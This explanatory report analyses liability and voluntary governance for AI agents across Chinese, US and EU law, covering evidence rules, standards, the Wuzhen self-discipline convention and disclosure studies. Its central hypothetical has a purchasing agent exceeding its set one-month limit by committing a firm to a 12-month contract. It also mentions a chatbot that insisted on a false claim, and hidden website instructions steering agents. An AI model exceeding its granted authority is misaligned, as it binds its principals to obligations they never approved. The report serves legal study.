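An injured user often has only a bank statement, while the provider has the action log and the model. Under the opinion, courts can collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain. If a party refuses without good reason to produce electronic data it controls, the court may accept the other side's claim about what the data would show. 新京报's commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) calls unequal access to evidence the biggest difficulty in AI disputes and expects the rule's value to depend on how firmly courts apply it.

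The rule works against a provider that withholds a log, but less clearly against one that never made a useful log or deleted it after the six months the law requires. Users should therefore ask for the logs early.

Judges must also check whether technical evidence is reliable. Sun reports that for blockchain records, they should examine whether the data was authentic before upload and whether the platform is reliable. For AI-generated evidence, they should consider how the prompt was worded and whether repeated tests give consistent results. Repeated tests may not settle a dispute about an agent, since a model may not repeat the mistake when an expert reruns the task.

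### An annual contract for office supplies

Suppose a small design firm in Hangzhou uses a purchasing agent from a software company. The manager restricts it to office supplies, spending of up to 3,000 yuan a month, and commitments of up to one month. A supplier offers a discount on its annual plan, and the agent signs up for 12 months at 2,500 yuan a month. Each payment is below the monthly limit, but the total commitment is 30,000 yuan. The manager notices when the second delivery arrives.

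No court in China or the United States appears to have published a judgment in a case like this, so the answers below are predictions based on older rules.

China's Civil Code has rules for human representatives who exceed their authority. Under Article 171, a contract they make this way does not bind the person they represent unless that person ratifies it. Article 172 makes an exception if the other side had good reason to believe the representative had authority. The design firm would like to rely on Article 171, but a Chinese court has held that AI cannot be a representative.

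In that case, reported by 浙江法治报 (2026), a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university. The chatbot described a campus inaccurately, insisted it was right, and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When Liang showed it the university's own information, it admitted the error and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court held that AI has no legal personality, cannot declare an intention of its own, and cannot act as anyone's messenger or agent. The promise of compensation therefore did not bind the chatbot's provider.

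The supplier has the better case that the annual plan binds the design firm. The firm might argue that its agent's acceptance was no more binding than the chatbot's promise of compensation, but the chatbot's provider had not set it up to make such promises, whereas the firm chose its agent to buy things. Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law provides that a contract made through an automated information system has legal effect for the party using the system, and it contains no exception for a system that departs from its instructions.

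The firm would probably also lose if a court applied the rules on human representatives by analogy, because the supplier received an order from a genuine company account and could not see the one-month limit. If the firm knowingly kept accepting deliveries, a court could also treat this as ratification under Article 503.

The answer could change if the agent had shown the supplier a delegation token stating the one-month limit, because the supplier would have had no good reason to believe that the agent could sign for a year. A limit stored only in the firm's own settings can support a claim against the software company, but it gives the firm little protection against a supplier that never saw it.

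The firm has few other ways out of the contract. Article 147 lets a party ask a court to cancel a contract it made under a serious misunderstanding, normally within 90 days of discovering the mistake. But the firm was unaware of this contract rather than mistaken about it, and even if a court cancelled the contract, it might make the firm compensate the supplier if the firm was at fault. The firm would have a much stronger case if the supplier had put hidden instructions on its website for agents to choose the annual plan, because the firm could then allege fraud.

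### Whether the software company is at fault

If the firm has to pay the supplier, it can try to recover the money from the software company. The firm's best first claim is for breach of the user agreement, because Chinese contract law generally does not require proof of fault. If the software company offered a setting for contract length but failed to enforce it, it has probably breached the agreement. The agreement may exclude liability, but Article 506 of the Civil Code invalidates such a clause where the company caused property loss deliberately or through gross negligence.

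In a tort claim, the firm has to prove fault, and courts are more cautious about purely financial losses. Article 3's factor on technically possible precautions would help the firm prove fault. A control program can compare 12 months with one month as easily as it compares two prices, so the software company would have trouble explaining why it checked only the prices.

The software company would be in a much better position if the manager had set no time limit and only told the agent to "keep us stocked with paper", because an annual plan is a plausible reading of that instruction. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, argue that users of generative AI usually have a duty to review its results, and that professional users who create high risks should also manage those risks. A firm that ignored the supplier's confirmation email for a month might have to bear part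 of the loss.

Chinese courts can divide losses in this way. In the state television report *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), the legal scholar Shen Weixing explains that for accidents involving assisted driving, each party pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are unclear. The supplies dispute would come under a different article, on fault by the injured party, but the calculation is similar. If leaving the contract cost the firm 10,000 yuan and a judge found the firm 30% responsible, it would recover 7,000 yuan.

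The records would matter in different ways:

| Record | What it could prove | Whom it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Permission record with a one-month limit | The agent exceeded its authority | The firm, against the software company |
| Permission record with no time limit | The firm left the choice open | The software company |
| Tool call accepting 12 months | The control program let the order through | The firm, against the software company |
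| Approval screen showing the contract length | The manager agreed to it | The supplier and the software company |
| Saved copy of the supplier's page | The page contained hidden instructions | The firm, against the supplier |

The first record alone would not free the firm from the contract, because it does not show what the supplier knew.

The firm would be less likely to get compensation if it had built the agent from free open-source code. According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), also from the People's Court Daily, courts may find a developer not liable if it supplies code modules free of charge and publicly explains their functions and security risks. That provision is in the opinion's section on intellectual property, so it is unclear whether it would protect OpenClaw's developers from claims by a user who lost money or files.

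### The same contract under American law

If the design firm were in California, the contract would probably still bind it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows contracts of this kind, but the supplier would have to show that the agent's act counts as the firm's own. Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract made by an electronic agent is valid only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

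Common-law agency rules do not clearly let the firm avoid liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program cannot be a legal agent, and its user bears the consequences if it malfunctions. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had mistakenly reinstated. The Ninth Circuit also treated Perplexity's assistant as its user's tool, although that case concerned access to computers, not contracts.

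All this law either predates language models or concerns something else. A court could decide that a program that chooses between suppliers and contract terms is more like an employee than a faulty calculator, and apply the rules on authority by analogy. The supplier might still win through apparent authority, which protects someone who reasonably relies on what the principal has said or done. Giving the agent a company account arguably signalled that it could place orders. Whether that signal covers a year-long commitment would depend on what is normal in the trade.

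The firm could also plead mistake. American courts may cancel a contract for one side's mistake if the other side knew or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. But they can refuse if the mistaken party bore the risk, and a firm that lets software buy unsupervised arguably does. The electronic transactions act's rule on errors protects individuals who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it doesn't cover a firm whose own agent makes the mistake.

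A claim against the software company would depend mainly on its terms of service, which often cap compensation at the fees paid. In many states, the economic loss rule also bars negligence claims when only money was lost. California's AB 316 would stop the company from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but the firm suing it would still have to prove the rest of its case.

### What the EU's new liability rules cover

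The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Its ability to learn after release is relevant to that assessment, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces. If an attacker exploits a security flaw, the attacker's part in the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. This rule could matter for prompt injection, but a court would first have to decide whether vulnerability to it is a defect, given that no model resists it completely.

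Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

None of this would help the design firm, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The Directive also excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. A private user whose agent destroys family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them, but not the cost of an unwanted subscription or money the agent sends to a thief, because the Directive does not cover purely financial losses. It also excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for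 it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to bring by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The contract and tort laws of the 27 member states therefore still largely govern financial losses caused by agents.

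### Whether following a standard should protect a company

If the software company in the supplies example had passed every test in a voluntary standard for agents, should that protect it from the firm's claim?

Companies have a good argument that complying with a standard should limit their liability. Under Article 3, judges assess what precautions were possible, and a judge who knows how the accident happened can easily imagine one more check that would have prevented it. A standard sets out what is expected beforehand. It also gives small developers a list of precautions they can afford and insurers a basis for setting premiums. If a company that spends money on compliance faces the same liability as one that does not, fewer companies will follow voluntary standards. The Supreme People's Court shares part of this concern. Zhao reports that it chose the fault rule to avoid excessive liability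 while the industry is young.

The argument against making conformity a shield from liability is that companies help write the standards. If conformity ended every claim, they could limit their own liability by keeping the tests easy, and the injured person would have had no say in those tests. Standards also fall behind new attacks. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry did not carry them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

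Current law mostly treats compliance with standards as evidence. Under the Chinese opinion, judges consider a company's preventive measures when assessing fault, but those measures don't automatically excuse the company. The EU's Product Liability Directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements, but does not presume that a product is safe because it meets them. The Texas defence for companies that follow NIST's framework applies to state enforcement, not private claims for compensation.

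Some proposals would give standards more weight. Liu Ruishuang (2025), in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨*, suggests that legislators set a "reasonable AI" standard and compliance duties for operators of medical AI, and tie liability to both. Legislators would then decide how demanding the standard is, which partly answers the objection that companies write their own rules.

Meeting a standard should not fully shield a company from liability, because it can be good evidence of care only for the failures the standard tests. If the software company's standard included a test in which an agent tried to exceed a contract's permitted length, and the product passed, a judge should hesitate to call the company careless over a rare failure. If the standard tested only spending limits, passing it is almost no evidence that the company took care to prevent an unauthorized 12-month commitment at 2,500 yuan a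 month. If customers had already reported the same fault, the certificate should not excuse the company for failing to fix it.

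## Whether companies follow rules that carry no direct penalty

For now, most of what governments have written specifically about agents works only if companies choose to follow it. China's mandatory standard on agent safety is at least a year away, and few people will sue over an unwanted 640-yuan hotel booking.

### The case for guidance and the case against it

Supporters of guidance base their case on how quickly agents change. The opening principles of the Implementation Opinions, in Geopolitechs' translation, call for a framework that adapts to the technology and encourages industry to govern itself. If a recommended control proves useless, TC260 can drop it from the next year's framework, whereas a legislature would have to amend a statute that companies had already spent money obeying.

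In *Experimentalist Governance*, Xu argues that China should govern AI through a series of experiments, with flexible rules that officials revise as results come in. The proposal includes exempting some participants from liability, which would encourage companies to take part but could leave people injured by a failed experiment to bear their own losses.

Guidance also gives companies a common target. If 40 companies sell purchasing agents and each decides which orders need approval, a customer has to study 40 designs. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue aims other than avoiding legal risk, and use one approach in countries with different legal systems.

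The same researchers also give many of the reasons to doubt that companies will follow rules without penalties. A company can stay out, sign and do nothing, keep only part of its promise, or act in ways that nobody can verify. Its public promise may still give the impression that it has dealt with the problem. Staufer, Feng and colleagues surveyed 30 agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) and concluded that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require it. Vague wording makes the problem worse, because a company that has to set "clear boundaries" for its agent can claim to have done so by pointing to a paragraph in its user agreement.

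None of these arguments justifies leaving compliance unchecked. Officials learn from an experiment only if companies report what they did, including what went wrong.

### What makes compliance worth the money

A company that cares only about money complies when:

Cost of compliance < chance of detection × fine + profit it would otherwise lose

Suppose a company must spend 1 million yuan to build a program that enforces users' spending limits. The law sets a fine of 5 million yuan for leaving it out, but officials detect only one breach in ten. The expected penalty is 0.5 million yuan, so the company saves money by ignoring the law. Officials would have to double the fine or the detection rate to make the two choices cost the same.

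Now suppose there is no fine, but an app store or public buyer worth 2 million yuan in profit accepts only agents with the program. The company will spend 1 million to keep 2 million. A voluntary standard can therefore have more effect than a law that officials rarely enforce, provided the buyer checks:

| Situation | Expected loss from ignoring the rule | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|
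| 5 million fine, 10% chance of detection | 0.5 million yuan | No |
| 5 million fine, 30% chance of detection | 1.5 million yuan | Yes |
| No fine, buyer worth 2 million tests every product | 2 million yuan | Yes |
| No fine, same buyer catches one false claim in four | 0.5 million yuan | No |

A hypothetical company would have to spend 1 million yuan to comply with a rule. The fine for an ordinary breach of China's Cybersecurity Law would not justify that expense even if detection were certain, because it is at most 50,000 yuan unless the company ignores an order to correct the breach. A serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan. Even with a 10% chance of detection, that maximum would mean an expected fine of 5 million yuan, enough to justify the expense.

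Companies may also comply early because they expect a binding rule. If a company thinks there is an 80% chance that the mandatory standard will require the same program, and adding it to a finished product would cost 1.5 million yuan, the expected cost of waiting is 1.2 million yuan. Chinese developers have reason to take such a forecast seriously because non-binding tests for chatbots have already become a practical condition of release.

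The formula leaves out damages claims, reputation and engineers who would build a safe product anyway. It also treats compliance as all or nothing, although a company can pay for only the visible part. If a written safety policy costs 50,000 yuan and satisfies the app store, the company has no financial reason to spend the other 950,000 on controls that work.

### The convention launched at Wuzhen

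On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations launched the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, led the group. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Douyin, Huawei, Xiaomi, Baidu and the security companies Qi-Anxin and 360 among the other members. The China Federation of Internet Societies, which the CAC supervises, organised the drafting. The convention responds directly to the Opinions' call for industry self-discipline, so it is less independent of the state than its name suggests.

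ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments. Three, on security, governance and users' rights, mainly restrain companies. The rest are mostly about connecting agents and spreading their use.

Science and Technology Daily reports that the security commitment covers risk assessment, monitoring, control of agents' behaviour and circuit breakers for abnormal activity. Members also promise to share information about risks and to "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. Because of the word "strive", a member whose store distributed a malicious skill could still have kept this promise if it had tried to prevent it.

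Members are to develop compliance tests and jointly resist the use of agents for algorithmic exploitation or underground business, according to 每经网's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026). They also promise to protect users' rights to know, to choose and to keep ultimate control, which largely repeats item 6 of the Opinions.

The commitment on connecting agents shows that signing may change a company's behavior little. Tencent's and Alibaba's apps first obstructed ByteDance's phone assistant in December 2025, and by mid-October 2026 both companies had formally refused it access under ByteDance's new protocol. In November they signed the commitment alongside ByteDance's Douyin. All of them promised to lower barriers between agents "in an orderly way", through equal consultation and with respect for one another's legitimate interests, terms that Tencent can meet while still refusing the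 assistant.

The founding members say they will take the lead in carrying out the convention and accept supervision by industry organisations and the public, though a customer can hardly supervise a control program that runs on Alibaba's servers. The members announced no inspector, reporting deadline or sanction. China.com reports that they will review the convention periodically, but this means revising its text, not auditing its members.

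In a commentary carried by DoNews, the business data company Tianyancha says that the convention is not compulsory. It suggests watching whether users know what they have authorized, whether companies keep the important records, and whether they can find and stop a task that goes wrong. Outsiders could check the first by using the product, but they would need the company's cooperation for much of the rest. It is also too early to assess some commitments. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told Science and Technology Daily that connections between different companies' agents were still undergoing technical validation.

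Zhou Yuanwei writes in *Legal Daily* that when companies work on the same task, the maker of a payment tool may discover a defect but be unable to stop the agents using it. The company running those agents could stop them but may not know about the defect. Zhou wants industry rules to specify who must warn whom and how the recipient must respond. The rules should also state how a company accepts them, because working on a task with members does not by itself bind a company.

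Zhou also proposes model clauses for user agreements that cover failed tasks and mistaken actions. Such clauses could make a voluntary rule enforceable, since a user can sue a company for breaking its contract. Similarly, in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice under consumer protection law.

Several such pledges now overlap. In July, Tencent, Baidu, Meituan and 28 other companies were the first to sign a convention on personal information in agents, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). The August payment convention sets a clearer point for checking compliance than the Wuzhen text, because members must notify their association before launching some services.

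### Credit ratings and informal pressure

Item 14 of the Opinions calls for exploring voluntary credit evaluation schemes, in which industry organisations would rate the companies that join. The ministries have not yet specified the criteria or which organisations would do the rating.

A low rating does a company almost no harm unless others act on it. If public buyers exclude companies below a certain grade, the rating has the same effect as the 2-million-yuan customer in the calculation above. Since 2020, the State Council has required disciplinary measures for poor credit to rest on law, regulations or central policy, so official penalties based on ratings need separate authority.

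Voluntary membership also tends to attract developers that receive few complaints, because they gain from publishing their ratings, while developers that hide defects do better to stay out. If a member does hide a defect, evaluators would have trouble finding it unless they test products themselves or hear from the member's customers and staff.

Regulators have a stronger tool in the summons, or *yuetan* (约谈), in which officials call in a company's managers and tell them what to fix. Although the practice is informal in style, the Cybersecurity Law allows provincial and higher authorities to summon the head of a network operator when they find a significant security risk, and it requires the operator to correct the risk.

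In April 2021, China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Three days later, the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the tax authority called in 34 internet companies and gave them a month to find and correct their own violations. Most of these companies had not been fined themselves, but they knew about Alibaba's fine when they published pledges to obey the law.

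The same logic could apply to agents. If a company earns 3 million yuan a month from a new product and expects a displeased official to delay its filing by a month, it would spend 1 million yuan on a control that no law requires. This pressure is fast and flexible, but it is hard to predict or challenge, and officials can apply it far more easily to Tencent than to the thousands of small developers who publish skills.

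| Lever | What the company commits to | Who checks | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuzhen convention | Eight general commitments | Industry organisations and the public, with no announced procedure | Reputation |
| Credit evaluation | A rating of its conduct, if it joins | Industry organisations | Its rating, and customers who rely on it |
| Informal pressure | Correcting what officials identify | The regulator | Goodwill, time and possibly a formal penalty |

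### What agent developers disclose

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Staufer and colleagues. They chose 30 widely used agents and searched public sources up to 31 December 2025 for 45 kinds of information about each. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, which gave 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no information for 135 of those entries (56%).

Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information on third-party testing. Only four agents had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Developers reported capability test scores for nine agents, so at least some published capability results but no safety results.

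Safety information was missing for 66% of the entries on agents for businesses, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while Moonshot's and Manus's products had it in one. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that worked autonomously had none.

Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's had a published safety framework. Two native speakers checked the Chinese material, but the researchers caution that the other companies may have safety procedures they do not publish. Chinese companies often send test results to a regulator rather than to the public, so judging them by what they publish probably makes them look worse than they are.

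The University of Cambridge's summary, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, describes developers as withholding evidence of safety practices. This goes further than the data, which don't show whether a company hid its test results or never ran the tests. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition, also found plenty of information on what agents could do and little on safety. The selection criteria changed between the two editions, so their figures do not show whether disclosure improved.

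The index is good evidence of what outsiders can check, since it covers the same kind of product. It is weaker evidence of broken promises, because many of the developers had never promised to publish this information. In the 2025 data, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. The EU has required such disclosure since August 2026, so a later edition could help show how much difference a legal duty makes.

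### How companies scored on their White House promises

Wang and colleagues examined whether 16 AI companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments they signed with the White House from July 2023 onward, on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's published material up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each one.

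The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% in that category, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero on security may have taken precautions but kept them secret, which is sensible when they are meant to prevent theft. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. The study also has no comparison group, so we cannot tell from it how much the promises changed what companies did. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, but this may be because the more careful companies signed first.

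The study concerns models and American politics rather than agents and Chinese politics, but the promises it covers closely resemble the Wuzhen convention. In both cases, leading companies made general public promises, and nobody set up a way to monitor them. Companies scored low on weight security, and they could also do poorly on permission checks and action logs for agents, because these are just as hard to see from outside.

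Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and verifiable by the public. The Wuzhen commitments do poorly on all three. A phone manufacturer, a consumer lender and a security company signed the same eight commitments. A more useful commitment on circuit breakers would require a company's agents to stop making tool calls within five seconds of a stop command, and require the company to publish an outside laboratory's test of this every six months.

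### What filing and labelling can show

A company that skips a required filing can lose access to the Chinese market before officials fine anyone, because app stores can enforce the rule. About two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, Apple removed many ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed a licence.

More than 700 models had been registered by the end of 2025, but that total does not show how many companies should have registered. The CAC's 2026 campaign, which targeted failure to file among other things, suggests that some had not complied. A filing is also weak evidence of how a product behaves a year after release. This evidence is therefore most relevant to agents in sensitive sectors, where regulators may make filing a condition of use. It is much less relevant to office agents, whose makers would assess themselves.

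Labelling has been compulsory since September 2025, but compliance is hard to measure from content found online because unlabelled AI images are hard to recognise. Researchers could instead request 100 images from each service and count how many are labelled. They could test agents in a similar way by giving 50 shopping agents a spending limit of 2,000 yuan, showing each an attractive hotel offer at 2,300 yuan, and counting how many book it without asking.

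None of this evidence measures the effect of the Implementation Opinions. The agent index stopped collecting data four months before the ministries issued them, and the White House study 16 months before. To isolate the Opinions' effect, researchers would have to compare the permissions, logs and stop controls of Chinese agents before and after May 2026, preferably alongside similar agents sold elsewhere. Even that comparison could be skewed, because the OpenClaw warnings in March may already have led companies to tighten their settings. Providers have also replaced many of the cloud agents that were on sale that spring, so researchers may need the companies' own records to find out how those products behaved.
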